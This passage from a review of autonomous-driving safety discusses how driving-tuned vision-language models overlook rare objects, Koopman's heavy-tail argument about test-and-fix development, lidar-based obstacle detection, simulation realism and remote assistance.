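| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ImpromptuVLA-7B | 47.7 → 32.2 | 68% | 31.0 → 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ImpromptuVLA-3B | 36.8 → 25.2 | 68% | 28.7 → 33.0 |
| InternVL2-4B | Mini-Intern-DriveLM | 37.1 → 13.3 | 36% | 30.0 → 33.1 |

Every driving model in the table answered traffic questions better than its general counterpart but mentioned fewer noteworthy objects. In one example, RecogDrive missed kerbs and rocks that the general model recognised, and planned an unsafe path.

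Mao and colleagues call this forgetting, but a model may instead have learned to leave some objects out of its answers. The test depends on which objects a model mentions without being asked about them specifically, and training on driving data can change which ones it mentions. A linear probe on the embeddings before and after training would show whether the information was still there. The test set also contains only rare scenes, so matching results for common scenes would be needed to show that models lose rare objects faster than common ones.

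Training fewer parameters did not solve the problem. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it preserved 64.6% of the original object score, compared with 64.3% for training all the parameters. The researchers' own method also leaves the original model unchanged, but selects learned prompts and small add-on networks to suit each question and scene. It preserved 79.0% and raised the score on traffic questions from 28.7 to 41.0, but the adapted model still mentioned fewer of the noteworthy objects than the original.

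### Koopman's argument about unlimited surprises

Developers usually improve a driving system by testing it, recording its failures and fixing them. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) used a simple calculation to show when this approach fails. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its makers test it for a billion miles and fix every problem they find. How well this works depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

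| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Share of kinds met during the test | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Practically unlimited | 1.01 million |

The test produces about 1,000 surprises whether there are 100 kinds or 100,000. With 100 kinds, each comes up about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. With 100,000, nearly every surprise is of a new kind, and fixing 1,000 kinds removes only 1% of the danger. Engineers could use the Good-Turing estimate to tell the two cases apart, because almost every kind met in the second case would have appeared exactly once.

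Capturing such surprises takes far more driving than the published datasets contain. If one occurs every million miles, the 6.4 million miles that Xu and colleagues searched would contain about six. Improving recognition by collecting more ordinary driving data would take exponentially more of it, as it does with web pictures.

Koopman's figures are illustrative rather than measured, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. The argument also rests on the assumption that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and one fix works for a whole group, as a fix for sofas might also work for mattresses and wardrobes. Each group would then come up once every billion miles on average, so the test would include about 63% of them. After the fixes, the car would go about 2.7 million miles between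 surprises instead of 1.01 million. With only 100 groups, the fixes would remove practically all the surprises.

The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says that generalising from recorded data to wider classes of unusual situation will help, but that simply driving, finding failures and fixing them may still not be enough if the tail is heavy. How much a fix generalises therefore matters as much as how many miles a car has driven.

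### Obstacles without names, lidar and simulation

Detecting obstacles without naming them aims to cover many kinds of object with one fix. The procedure that Li and colleagues used to find candidates for CODA can also detect obstacles this way. They compared it with Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector, on the corner cases from KITTI, which they had selected without using it. The table shows the share of objects each method found. The overlap is how closely the predicted box has to match the true one.

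| Method | Medium objects, 50% overlap | Large objects, 50% | Medium objects, 30% | Large objects, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| Lidar grouping | 23.8% | 44.9% | 39.6% | 63.9% |

Grouping lidar points found two to five times as many large objects. The method needed no training examples of them because an object such as a sofa reflects laser pulses even if no training image shows one on a road.

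The scores leave out false alarms, which matter because a car that brakes unnecessarily can cause a crash. In ONCE, the procedure flagged about 100,000 scenes, and people found corner cases in about one in a hundred of them. Many of the others may have contained real objects that were familiar or not in the car's path, but a car could not brake every time the procedure flagged something. The procedure also discards small and distant objects, and it needs trained models to separate obstacles from buildings and plants, so it still depends on what those models have learned.

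Object names also remain useful for predicting movement. A detector that reports only "obstacle" would let the car stop for a stroller in its path, but would give little indication of whether a stroller at the kerb is about to cross. Ma and colleagues argue that mistaking a child for an adult is better than missing the child, and their alternative score gives partial credit for such misclassifications.

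Simulation can produce dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen, but its results depend on how realistic the rare events are. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that current models of driving behaviour often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare behaviour poorly. They propose a formula with one or two adjustable numbers that fits extreme behaviour better. The formula could make sudden braking by people and self-driving cars more realistic, but developers would still have to think of unusual objects to add, such as a sofa on the road. Wagner and colleagues also point out that simulated camera images from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can look quite different from real ones.

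Another option is to let a person take over. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recommends remote assistance for situations the car cannot handle, but warns that the industry needs to take the effectiveness of that assistance more seriously. Unless someone is watching constantly, the car has to detect when it needs help. Bolte and colleagues intended their detector partly for this purpose, but it ignores strollers and sofas, so it would not trigger a request for help when the car mistakes a stroller for background.
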